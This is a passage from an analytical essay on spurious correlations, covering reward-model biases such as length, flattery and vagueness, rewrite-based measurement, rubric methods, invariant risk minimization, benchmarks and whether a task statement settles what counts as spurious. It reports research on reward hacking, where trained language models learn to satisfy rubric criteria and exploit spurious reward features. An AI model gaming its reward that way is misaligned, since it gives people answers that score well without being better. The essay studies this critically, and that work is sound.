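Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) set out in *RATE* to measure how much a feature changes a reward model's scores. Comparing the long answers in a dataset with the short ones wouldn't isolate the effect of length, because the answers may differ in other ways. A language model can be asked to rewrite each answer so that only the feature changes, but it tends to change other things too. In one test, the researchers added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite them to begin with a consonant. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 because GPT-4o had also corrected the typos. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Neither rewrite has typos, so comparing them correctly shows that the first letter made no difference.

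The rewriting method works if rewriting has the same side effects in both directions, and if those side effects add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. With it, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length than simple comparisons suggest, and they think reports of length bias may mostly reflect poor measurement. The same doubt applies to *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), which reports that several reward models give longer maths answers lower scores. The paper compares average scores for answers of different lengths, and the longer answers may belong to harder problems.

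The user of RATE chooses the feature and writes the instruction for changing it. Reber and colleagues measured the effects of helpfulness and length in the same way, and nothing in the procedure indicates which effect should be large and which should be zero. The instruction also partly defines the feature. Reber and colleagues note that one could ask for a "more helpful" answer, or for a more helpful answer with additional relevant information. The second instruction will usually make the answer longer as well.

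### Asking people which answer they prefer

One way to judge a measured effect is to compare it with people's preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) does this for five features chosen in advance: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The researchers used RATE's double rewriting to make pairs of answers, and three people voted on each of 100 pairs per feature. The voters were paid participants, except for vagueness, where the researchers voted themselves because the questions required expert knowledge.

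On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of voters on 39.4% of the pairs. They scored the longer answer higher in 60.1% of the length pairs, while the majority preferred it in only 33.7%. For lists, the models strongly favored the more structured answer, but so did people, and the models and the majority disagreed on only 12.6% of the pairs. If the majority sets the standard, favoring lists is hardly a fault in these models.

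For length, however, the majority vote is a weak standard. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate of 71.9%, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, and leaving out pairs without a clear winner. At that rate, the voters were unanimous on only about 16% of the remaining pairs. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous 25% of the time, though the voters could also declare a tie, which makes unanimity less likely. Many of the majorities could therefore have gone the other way with different voters. The longer answers may also contain more than padding. In the paper's example about exercise, the longer version adds that people should exercise at least 30 minutes a day.

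To reduce the disagreement, the researchers trained the reward models on new pairs in which the answer with the added feature always loses. Disagreement with the majority fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. With so few pairs, only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are larger than the margin of error. The researchers measured the models against a survey of opinion, as in descriptive annotation, but trained them by the rule that all five features are faults, including the lists that people liked.

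### When a language model writes the list

Another approach is to list what *should* count and treat everything else as spurious. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, prefer this because nobody can list every feature that a reward model might exploit. Their method, Crome, assumes that the true reward for an answer A to a question Q depends only on its "causal attributes" C(A):

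R*(Q, A) = f(Q, C(A)).

They give accuracy and relevance as examples of causal attributes, and length, formatting and politeness as examples of spurious ones. But they leave the list to a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. They give it two answers to each question, and it lists five attributes with weights that add up to 1. It then rewrites the answer people rejected to improve one attribute at a time, and the one people chose to make one attribute worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version of each answer.

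Crome also trains on pairs of answers matched with an unrelated question, and it labels each pair a tie. Hardly anyone would dispute these labels, since neither answer is useful for that question. But the tie applies to every difference between the two answers, whether in accuracy or in bullet points, so it can't teach the reward model which differences matter for the original question. The model depends on Gemini's list and on the preferences people recorded for that.

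The results are good. The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on the same small language model. RRM is a rival method, RewardBench is the predecessor of RewardBench2, and reWordBench alters RewardBench's texts with paraphrases, typos and other changes that should not affect which answer is better.

| Reward model | Held-out preferences | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
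| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

Crome has no advantage on the held-out preferences, which come from the same collection as the training data. Its largest gain over ordinary training is on reWordBench, whose builders had already decided which changes should not matter. In another test, GPT-4 compared answers selected by Crome and by an ordinary reward model. When each model had 32 answers to choose from, Crome won 44.8% of the comparisons and lost 21.9%. Srivastava and colleagues had told GPT-4 to focus on content "rather than on aspects like writing style, formatting, length, or politeness", unless these affected how clear or useful the answer was. These instructions gave GPT-4 the researchers' view of what is spurious, but GPT-4 had to interpret the exception itself.

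A language model can also be trained to write lists that match people's choices. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), a model writes rubrics, or lists of scoring criteria, and earns a reward of about 1 when its rubric ranks two answers as people did and −1 when it doesn't. Which features count therefore depends on the recorded label. If people preferred an answer because it was longer, a rubric that favours length earns as much as one that favours the qualities they should have judged.

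### Is a caveat padding?

Srivastava and colleagues publish one of Gemini's lists of attributes, for answers that give two potential causes of global warming in a table: accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. The list includes format and conciseness even though the researchers name formatting and length as typical spurious features. Including them is sensible for an answer in a table, but it means that neither feature is spurious for every question.

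Gemini added a sentence to the rejected answer to make it more complete, saying that global warming is complex and that the table lists only two potential causes. But Gemini's list also includes "unnecessary introductory or concluding phrases" as a fault under conciseness. The added sentence is a concluding phrase, so someone has to decide whether it is necessary.

Suppose a caveat raises an answer's completeness from 0.6 to 0.8, lowers its conciseness from 0.9 to 0.7, and has no other effect. If the total score is the weighted sum of the attributes, it changes by 0.2 times the difference between the two weights. The weights might depend on who will read the answer.

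| Intended reader | Weight of completeness | Weight of conciseness | Effect of the caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student new to the subject | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.04 |
| A speaker who needs a slide | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.04 |

The caveat counts as necessary care under the first rubric but as padding under the second. The answer gets the same completeness and conciseness scores under both rubrics, so checking those scores more carefully would not resolve the difference.

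Written rubrics probably favour the caveat. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined several collections of rubrics and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria about what an answer should avoid. Listing what an answer should include is easier than listing all the ways it could be bloated or misleading. After training with such rubrics, a language model's answers met more of the first kind of criterion (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of the second (49.6%, down from 51.6%).

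### Spurious relative to which reward?

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, also have a language model write criteria for each question, and they offer a formal definition that might seem to remove the need for judgment. Let R be the true reward. A criterion *s* is spurious if

|Cov(s, R)| ≤ ε

for some small ε, and relevant if its covariance with R is at least some larger threshold in size. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and is zero if they show no linear association. One of their examples is a student who needs to write an essay on Napoleon's influence and gets a superficial outline in bullet points, because the reward model has learned to associate bullet points with thorough answers.

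We can apply the definition to the version of the 200 customer replies where half the polite replies and half the blunt ones are factually correct, and raters like both politeness and correctness. We code politeness as 1 for polite replies and 0 for blunt ones.

| What R measures | Covariance of politeness with R |
|---|---|
| Whether the reply is correct | 0 |
| Whether it is both correct and polite | 0.125 |
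| Whether raters marked it good | 0.075 |

Politeness is spurious in the first row and, with a threshold of 0.05, relevant in the other two. Someone has to choose R before we can use the definition to classify politeness. Gupta and colleagues introduce R as the "ground-truth measure of response quality or correctness", but for these replies quality and correctness give different results.

Even once R is fixed, the covariance definition of "spurious" differs from Simon's causal one. In the earlier version of the example, where careful writers tend to be polite and raters ignore tone, politeness again has a covariance of 0.075 with the raters' verdicts. It therefore counts as relevant under the definition, although making a reply more polite would not improve its rating. The definition also conflicts with how other researchers use the word. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes reward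 models as relying on several spurious features that each carry some signal about quality, and warns that correcting for length alone may shift the pressure to flattery and expressed confidence. Under the covariance definition, a feature that carries a clear signal about quality would usually not be spurious.

Gupta and colleagues also prove that for any finite set of criteria, some possible true reward is uncorrelated with all of them. They take this as a reason to write new criteria for each question instead of using a fixed rubric. But the new criteria still produce a single total score for each answer, so by the same theorem some possible true reward is uncorrelated with that score too. New criteria may well fit the questions better, and the method did improve accuracy on RewardBench by 2.1%, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this without some assumption about the true reward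 R.

### Why builders may not be worried

Builders of reward models can fairly reply that most of their decisions are not contentious. When Gemini made the global warming answer less concise, it wrote three times that there are other causes, ending with "So basically, global warming has many causes." We can call that padding without a theory of helpfulness. Everyone would also agree that a correct answer to a maths problem is better than a wrong one, even if the correct one is long. A reward model that favours the padding or the wrong answer is faulty under any rubric a developer is likely to write, and fixing it is useful even if people still disagree about whether caveats should count.

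They can also say that a written rubric, like written guidelines for annotators, lets others inspect the decision. We can see that Gemini put format on its list, ask why, and change the weight. We can't do that with a reward model trained only on people's choices. Fein and colleagues' ranking of hedged answers is easy to dispute because they wrote it down.

This advantage depends on someone reading the rubrics. Crome started from about 60,000 pairs of answers, so at five attributes per pair, Gemini would have named about 300,000. Researchers could read only a sample. The listed words may also leave much of the decision open, as "unnecessary" did for the caveat, so a reader would have to check how the model applied them to particular answers.

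## Can generalization, human behaviour or harm settle the question instead?

A written rubric lists the features that should count, and people can dispute the list. Many researchers avoid writing one and instead ask whether a correlation holds in new data, whether a person would use it, or whether relying on it does harm. If one of these criteria worked, nobody would have to decide in advance which features are relevant to "helpful" or "toxic".

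### What 287 papers object to

Bell and Wang studied which criteria researchers use. They searched an online database for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" or "shortcut" and found 713 papers. They screened a random 200, kept the 49 that were relevant, and added 16 often-cited papers from the reference lists. They each coded these 65 papers separately, then agreed on a set of categories. With an assistant, they applied the categories to the other 513 papers and kept 222.

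| Reason for objecting to a correlation | Papers | Share of 287 |
|---|---|---|
| It does not generalize to unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| It is not relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It is harmful | 80 | 28% |
| A human would not use it | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

A paper can appear in several rows. The search would have missed papers that call the same fault "bias" or "artifact", so the shares are only a rough guide to the field.

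One of Bell and Wang's examples fits the first four rows. A program trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to recognize a metal token that technicians place on the patient, which appears in the corner of the image. Both the token's position and the rate of pneumonia differed between hospitals. The token is not a sign of disease, the program may fail at a new hospital, no doctor would diagnose from it, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt someone. These criteria agree here, so we don't need to choose among them, but they often disagree in other cases.

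### Generalization, but to which texts?

Bell and Wang point out that no program can generalize to every possible dataset, because for any correlation, some possible dataset reverses it. For example, reviewers in one dataset might use "brilliant" only as an insult. If a correlation had to hold in every possible dataset, all correlations would be spurious, so researchers must have a narrower range in mind, and they rarely say which. For photographs, a "natural" change of setting could mean a different city or a different continent, and a correlation might hold in a different city but not on a different continent.

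*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to make the criterion precise. It calls a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. To find such correlations, it divides the training data into *environments*, such as different places or times. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand in green pastures and 90% do in another's, the link between cows and grass is strong but unstable. The goal is a program that relies on what stays the same across environments, such as the shape of the cow.

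Let Φ be a *representation*, which turns each input X into the features that a program will use. Φ passes their test if a single classifier working from those features is the best possible one in every environment at once. For the usual measures of error, this means that the average label among inputs with the same features,

E[Y | Φ(X) = h],

is the same in every environment for each value h that occurs in all of them. Among the representations that pass, they choose the one that gives the lowest error. A representation that discards everything can pass too, but it predicts badly.

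In a numerical example, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. The noise in X₁ and Y has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best weight for predicting Y from X₁ alone is 1 in both environments. The best weight for predicting Y from X₂ alone is 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second, so the test rejects X₂, the effect, and keeps X₁, the cause.

Since searching through all representations is impractical, they train a program to minimize

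Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ‖∇Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1,

where Rᵉ is the error in environment e and Φ now produces the prediction itself. The gradient measures how fast the error would change if we scaled all the predictions slightly up or down. If scaling them up would help in one environment and scaling them down would help in another, the program pays a penalty, whose strength is λ.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested its training method on pictures of handwritten digits. The label was 0 for digits up to four and 1 for higher digits, but it was reversed at random a quarter of the time. Each picture was coloured red or green, and the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test. Ordinary training led to 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test. The paper's method led to 70.8% and 66.9%,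 close to what a program achieved on pictures without colour. The program was not told to ignore colour, so it must have learned to do so from the differences between environments.

### Choosing the environments

Those differences can also support the opposite conclusion. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the same pooled data could have come from two different pairs of environments, one in which shape is the stable feature and one in which colour is. We can apply the paper's numbers to 800 customer replies. Correctness matches the label when a reply is correct and marked good, or incorrect and marked not good. Tone matches the label when a reply is polite and marked good, or blunt and marked not good. The table divides the 800 replies by the office that sent them, and then divides the same replies by date.

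| Group of replies | Correctness matches the label | Tone matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| Office A | 300 of 400 | 320 of 400 |
| Office B | 300 of 400 | 360 of 400 |
| January to June | 320 of 400 | 340 of 400 |
| July to December | 280 of 400 | 340 of 400 |

For the same replies and labels, correctness is stable and tone is spurious if the environments are the offices, but the reverse is true if the environments are the two halves of the year.

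Lin and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any pooled data, another process with different stable features could have produced the same data. Methods that infer the environments from the data must therefore rely on assumptions, which can fail. One such method reached 67.2% on the coloured digits, but only 17.8% on a version where colour rather than shape was the stable feature. Invariant risk minimization, which was given the true environments, reached 66.4% on the first version and 84.7% on the second.

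Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting data at random produces environments that are all alike, while splitting on arbitrary variables may "destroy the invariance of interest". Their theory allows only *valid interventions*, changes that leave the average label the same for any given values of its direct causes. To apply this rule, a developer must already have a belief about what those causes are. A developer who believes that correctness determines the label would reject the division by date, because the link between correctness and the label changed in July, but one who believes that tone determines it would reject the division by office.

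An experiment could settle what determines the *recorded* label, as we saw with rewritten replies, but the intended label might still be different. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue between two students, one of whom argues that most classifiers predict human annotations. If annotators everywhere judge in the same way, the relation between input and label is stable, and ordinary training should work well. But a company may want to find factually correct replies when all its raters reward courtesy. Their preference for polite replies would be the same in every office and every month, so tone would pass a test of stability as a legitimate feature.

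*Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance (2023)* includes the choice of how to group environments in its method. If a feature's link with the label varies across the full set of environments but is stable across some of them, the developer can divide the environments into groups and use the feature within each. A feature that is spurious for one general classifier may therefore be useful to several specialized ones. For example, "cold" might count as praise in a drinks group and as a complaint in a hot food group.

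Invariant risk minimization also has technical problems. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that, even in a linear model, it can rely on unstable features unless the environments outnumber the dimensions in which those features vary. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the practical version can miss the intended invariance on very simple problems and generalize worse than ordinary training. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) find that the amount of difference between environments matters most. If the spurious features behave alike in every environment, even unlimited data may not identify the stable ones. They also construct cases where an exhaustive search would find the stable features but no reasonably fast method could, given a plausible assumption about a related problem. Better methods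 may solve some of these problems, but someone would still have to choose the environments.

### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

Researchers usually test methods for removing spurious correlations on benchmarks, which also depend on an earlier choice about which correlations count as spurious. For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) generated about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. They paired breeds with backgrounds in the training data and changed the pairing in the test data, so a classifier that relied on backgrounds would fail. Treating backgrounds as spurious is reasonable in a test of dog recognition, but it was the researchers' decision. With the smaller of two image models, invariant risk minimization averaged 60.6% accuracy across six versions of the test, compared with 63.1% for ordinary training and 71.9% for the best method.

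Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that methods for removing spurious correlations often do well on one benchmark but not on others, which suggests that removing them isn't a single skill. They compared 22 methods by *worst-group accuracy*, a classifier's accuracy on the group it handles worst. A group is a combination of a label and a suspect feature, such as contradictions without a negation word. In previously published results, the best method on Waterbirds, the bird images described earlier, was the second-worst on another image benchmark, NICO++.

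They then proposed three requirements for a useful benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do. To measure similarity, they compared an ordinary model with one trained to give small groups more weight, and calculated how much better the second explained the labels of the worst group. The last column below shows how quickly a benchmark's agreement with the others fell as their values on this measure moved apart, so higher numbers are better. The other two columns are standard deviations in percentage points.

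| Benchmark | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Third requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetBG (images) | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MNLI (text) | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| CivilComments (text) | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Waterbirds (images) | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |

ImageNetBG fails all three requirements and MNLI fails the third. The evidence against MNLI is weaker than it looks, because Bell and colleagues warn that their measure of similarity is not comparable between image models and language models, and only two of their benchmarks contain text. They also blame MNLI's failure on its use for a purpose its builders didn't intend.

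These differences could arise even if researchers agreed on what is spurious, since benchmarks also vary in difficulty and in how easily a model can detect the suspect feature. Either way, a high score on one benchmark is poor evidence that a method will work elsewhere. Bell and colleagues suggest choosing the method that did best on the benchmark most like one's own data. This gave the best or joint-best result on five of eight datasets, but it never beat the usual practice of averaging all benchmarks by more than about two points. A developer must also have labelled the suspect feature already to find the most similar benchmark. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) similarly criticises the popular benchmarks, including MNLI and CivilComments, for requiring someone to know the relevant groups and features beforehand.

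### Which humans, and which of their habits?

Human behaviour seems to be a good standard for language, because people decide what words mean. If no reader would use a film's title to judge whether a review is favourable, a classifier shouldn't either.

However, as Lynch and colleagues note, people use context to make decisions too. Someone who knows that SNLI's premises describe photographs can reasonably guess "neutral" when a hypothesis contains "favorite". People also differ from one another. Bell and Wang cite a 2010 review that found that most psychological research used participants from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and that some central findings about visual perception changed substantially in other societies. If people differ even in how they see, we should expect them to differ more in what they find rude. Speakers of African American English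 and other raters may read the same tweet differently, and both readings are human-like.

Suppose we chose one group of people and measured their behaviour perfectly. We could still only separate their competence from their errors if we knew what they were supposed to be judging. In the reply example, the raters mark 28 of 50 polite but incorrect replies as good, and a human-like classifier would do the same. A company that wants factual correctness wouldn't want a program to copy this mistake, but a company that wants replies fit to send might think the raters were partly right to reward courtesy. Bell and Wang add that developers often want programs that outperform people or avoid their biases. A program that found a reliable sign of disease that doctors had overlooked would fail a strict test of human-likeness, but few patients would want its developers to stop it from using that sign.

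### True associations that people don't want a program to use

Unlike the other criteria, harm can count against a correlation that is accurate, stable and familiar to everyone. Bell and Wang give the example that most nurses are women and most chief executives of large American companies are men. Someone who asks an image generator for a nurse or a chief executive may get pictures that match these facts and still object that the pictures reinforce a stereotype.

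Suppose a recruitment site wants a text classifier to sort 2,000 short biographies by profession. Half are of nurses, 900 of them women, and half are of executives, 100 of them women. The biographies are so vague that only the pronouns give any clue. A classifier that guessed at random would get about 1,000 wrong. One that labelled every "she" a nurse and every "he" an executive would get only 200 wrong, but those 200 would be all the male nurses and all the female executives. The correlation is not an accident of the sample, and the classifier would do about as well in a similar country. People who object to it object to who bears the errors. The link between identity words and abuse in online comments is similar, since some minorities really are frequent targets.

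A historian who wanted only to estimate how many nurses appear in an archive might accept the same program. So whether the correlation does harm depends on how people use the output, and whether that harm outweighs 800 fewer errors depends on how we value accuracy and equal treatment. Bell and Wang describe this as a choice between representing the world as it is and as it could be.

Harm also doesn't match what researchers call spurious. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, 95% of the people with blond hair are women. Researchers routinely call this link between gender and hair colour spurious, but Bell and Wang doubt that a hair-colour classifier that used it would do much harm. An accurate spelling test may harm a candidate who fails it, but spelling is still relevant to the test. We would have to limit the criterion to *unjustified* harm, and we would often need to know whether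 the feature was relevant before we could apply it.

### The case that stating the task is enough

Someone could accept all these objections and argue that they prove very little, because every measurement needs a stated target. When a nurse weighs a patient in boots, the boots distort the reading if she wants the patient's weight, but not if she wants to know whether a stretcher will hold. That doesn't make weight subjective. Likewise, once a company says that "good" means factually correct, courtesy is in fact irrelevant, and anyone who disagrees has misunderstood the task or the reply. Bell and Wang themselves say that judging relevance requires a clear task specification. On this view, they have found careless specifications, which researchers can fix.

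The criterion of generalization also has some value. Invariance is, as Arjovsky and colleagues write, "a statistically testable quantity". In the table of 800 replies, tone matched the label 80% of the time in one office and 90% in the other. The gap is four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. A developer who saw it would have reason to investigate, whatever "good" meant. Hospitals and offices are also real divisions that nobody invented to get a particular verdict. The experiment with coloured digits shows that such divisions can expose a shortcut that the training data alone would hide.

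### Labels with an agreed standard

This reply mostly succeeds for labels such as "misspelled", "contradiction" or "factually correct". The weak thesis, that spuriousness is relative to a task, remains true but is harmless. Someone has to choose the task, just as someone has to decide to weigh a patient, but after that the disagreements are about facts or careless wording.

Even these tasks need to be stated precisely. For the X-ray program, "detect pneumonia" could mean judging what the lungs show, in which case the hospital is irrelevant. It could also mean estimating the chance that the patient has pneumonia, in which case a higher rate at one hospital is real evidence and the token is a crude proxy for it. A developer who chose one of these meanings would know how to treat the token. The choice depends on how doctors will use the program, and they could probably agree on it quickly.

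Instability is a warning sign that a correlation is spurious, but it doesn't define spuriousness. The word "sick" is relevant to a review's sentiment even though younger reviewers use it as praise and older ones use it as a complaint. And if courtesy sways every rater, its correlation with the label will be stable even though courtesy is irrelevant. When developers find that a correlation varies, they should investigate why. If they agree on what the label means, knowing the cause will usually settle whether the correlation is spurious.

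### Evaluative labels

With "toxic", "wrong" or "helpful", the reply depends on what counts as stating the task, because a statement settles which features matter only to the extent that its writer has already settled the dispute about them. Suppose a platform tells its annotators that a comment is toxic if it is disrespectful. Two annotators can accept this and still disagree about whether profanity between friends is disrespectful, so the statement hasn't settled which features matter. If the platform instead says that a comment is toxic if it contains any word on a list of 500, which features matter becomes a question of fact, but whoever wrote the list has already decided what the annotators were arguing about.

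Measurement has this problem too. An economist can count exactly how many households fall below a poverty line. But people who agree on every household's income and rent still dispute whether the line should allow for housing costs, because they disagree about what people need and what a society owes them. The count is objective once someone has drawn the line, and it is worth having, but we can't work out where to draw the line from the fact that all measurement needs a target.

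Defenders of the reply have a good answer for some classifiers. A designer can define "toxic" as whatever most of a platform's adult users would call toxic, and survey them to find out what that is. She needn't share their opinions, so the thesis that defining an evaluative task always involves a value judgment of one's own is too strong. If she only wants to predict what those users will say, the relevant features are the ones that affect their answers, even through prejudice.

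She loses this neutrality when the platform uses the predictions to delete comments. The platform is then treating the majority's opinion as a good enough reason to silence someone. A user whose dialect the majority finds rude can reasonably ask why, and pointing to how the task was defined would not answer him. There may be a correct answer, since many philosophers think moral questions have them, but neither the comments nor the survey contains it. The strong thesis therefore still holds for classifiers used in this way. The platform has to decide whether dialect should count, and it can be wrong about that even if its classifier predicts the survey perfectly.
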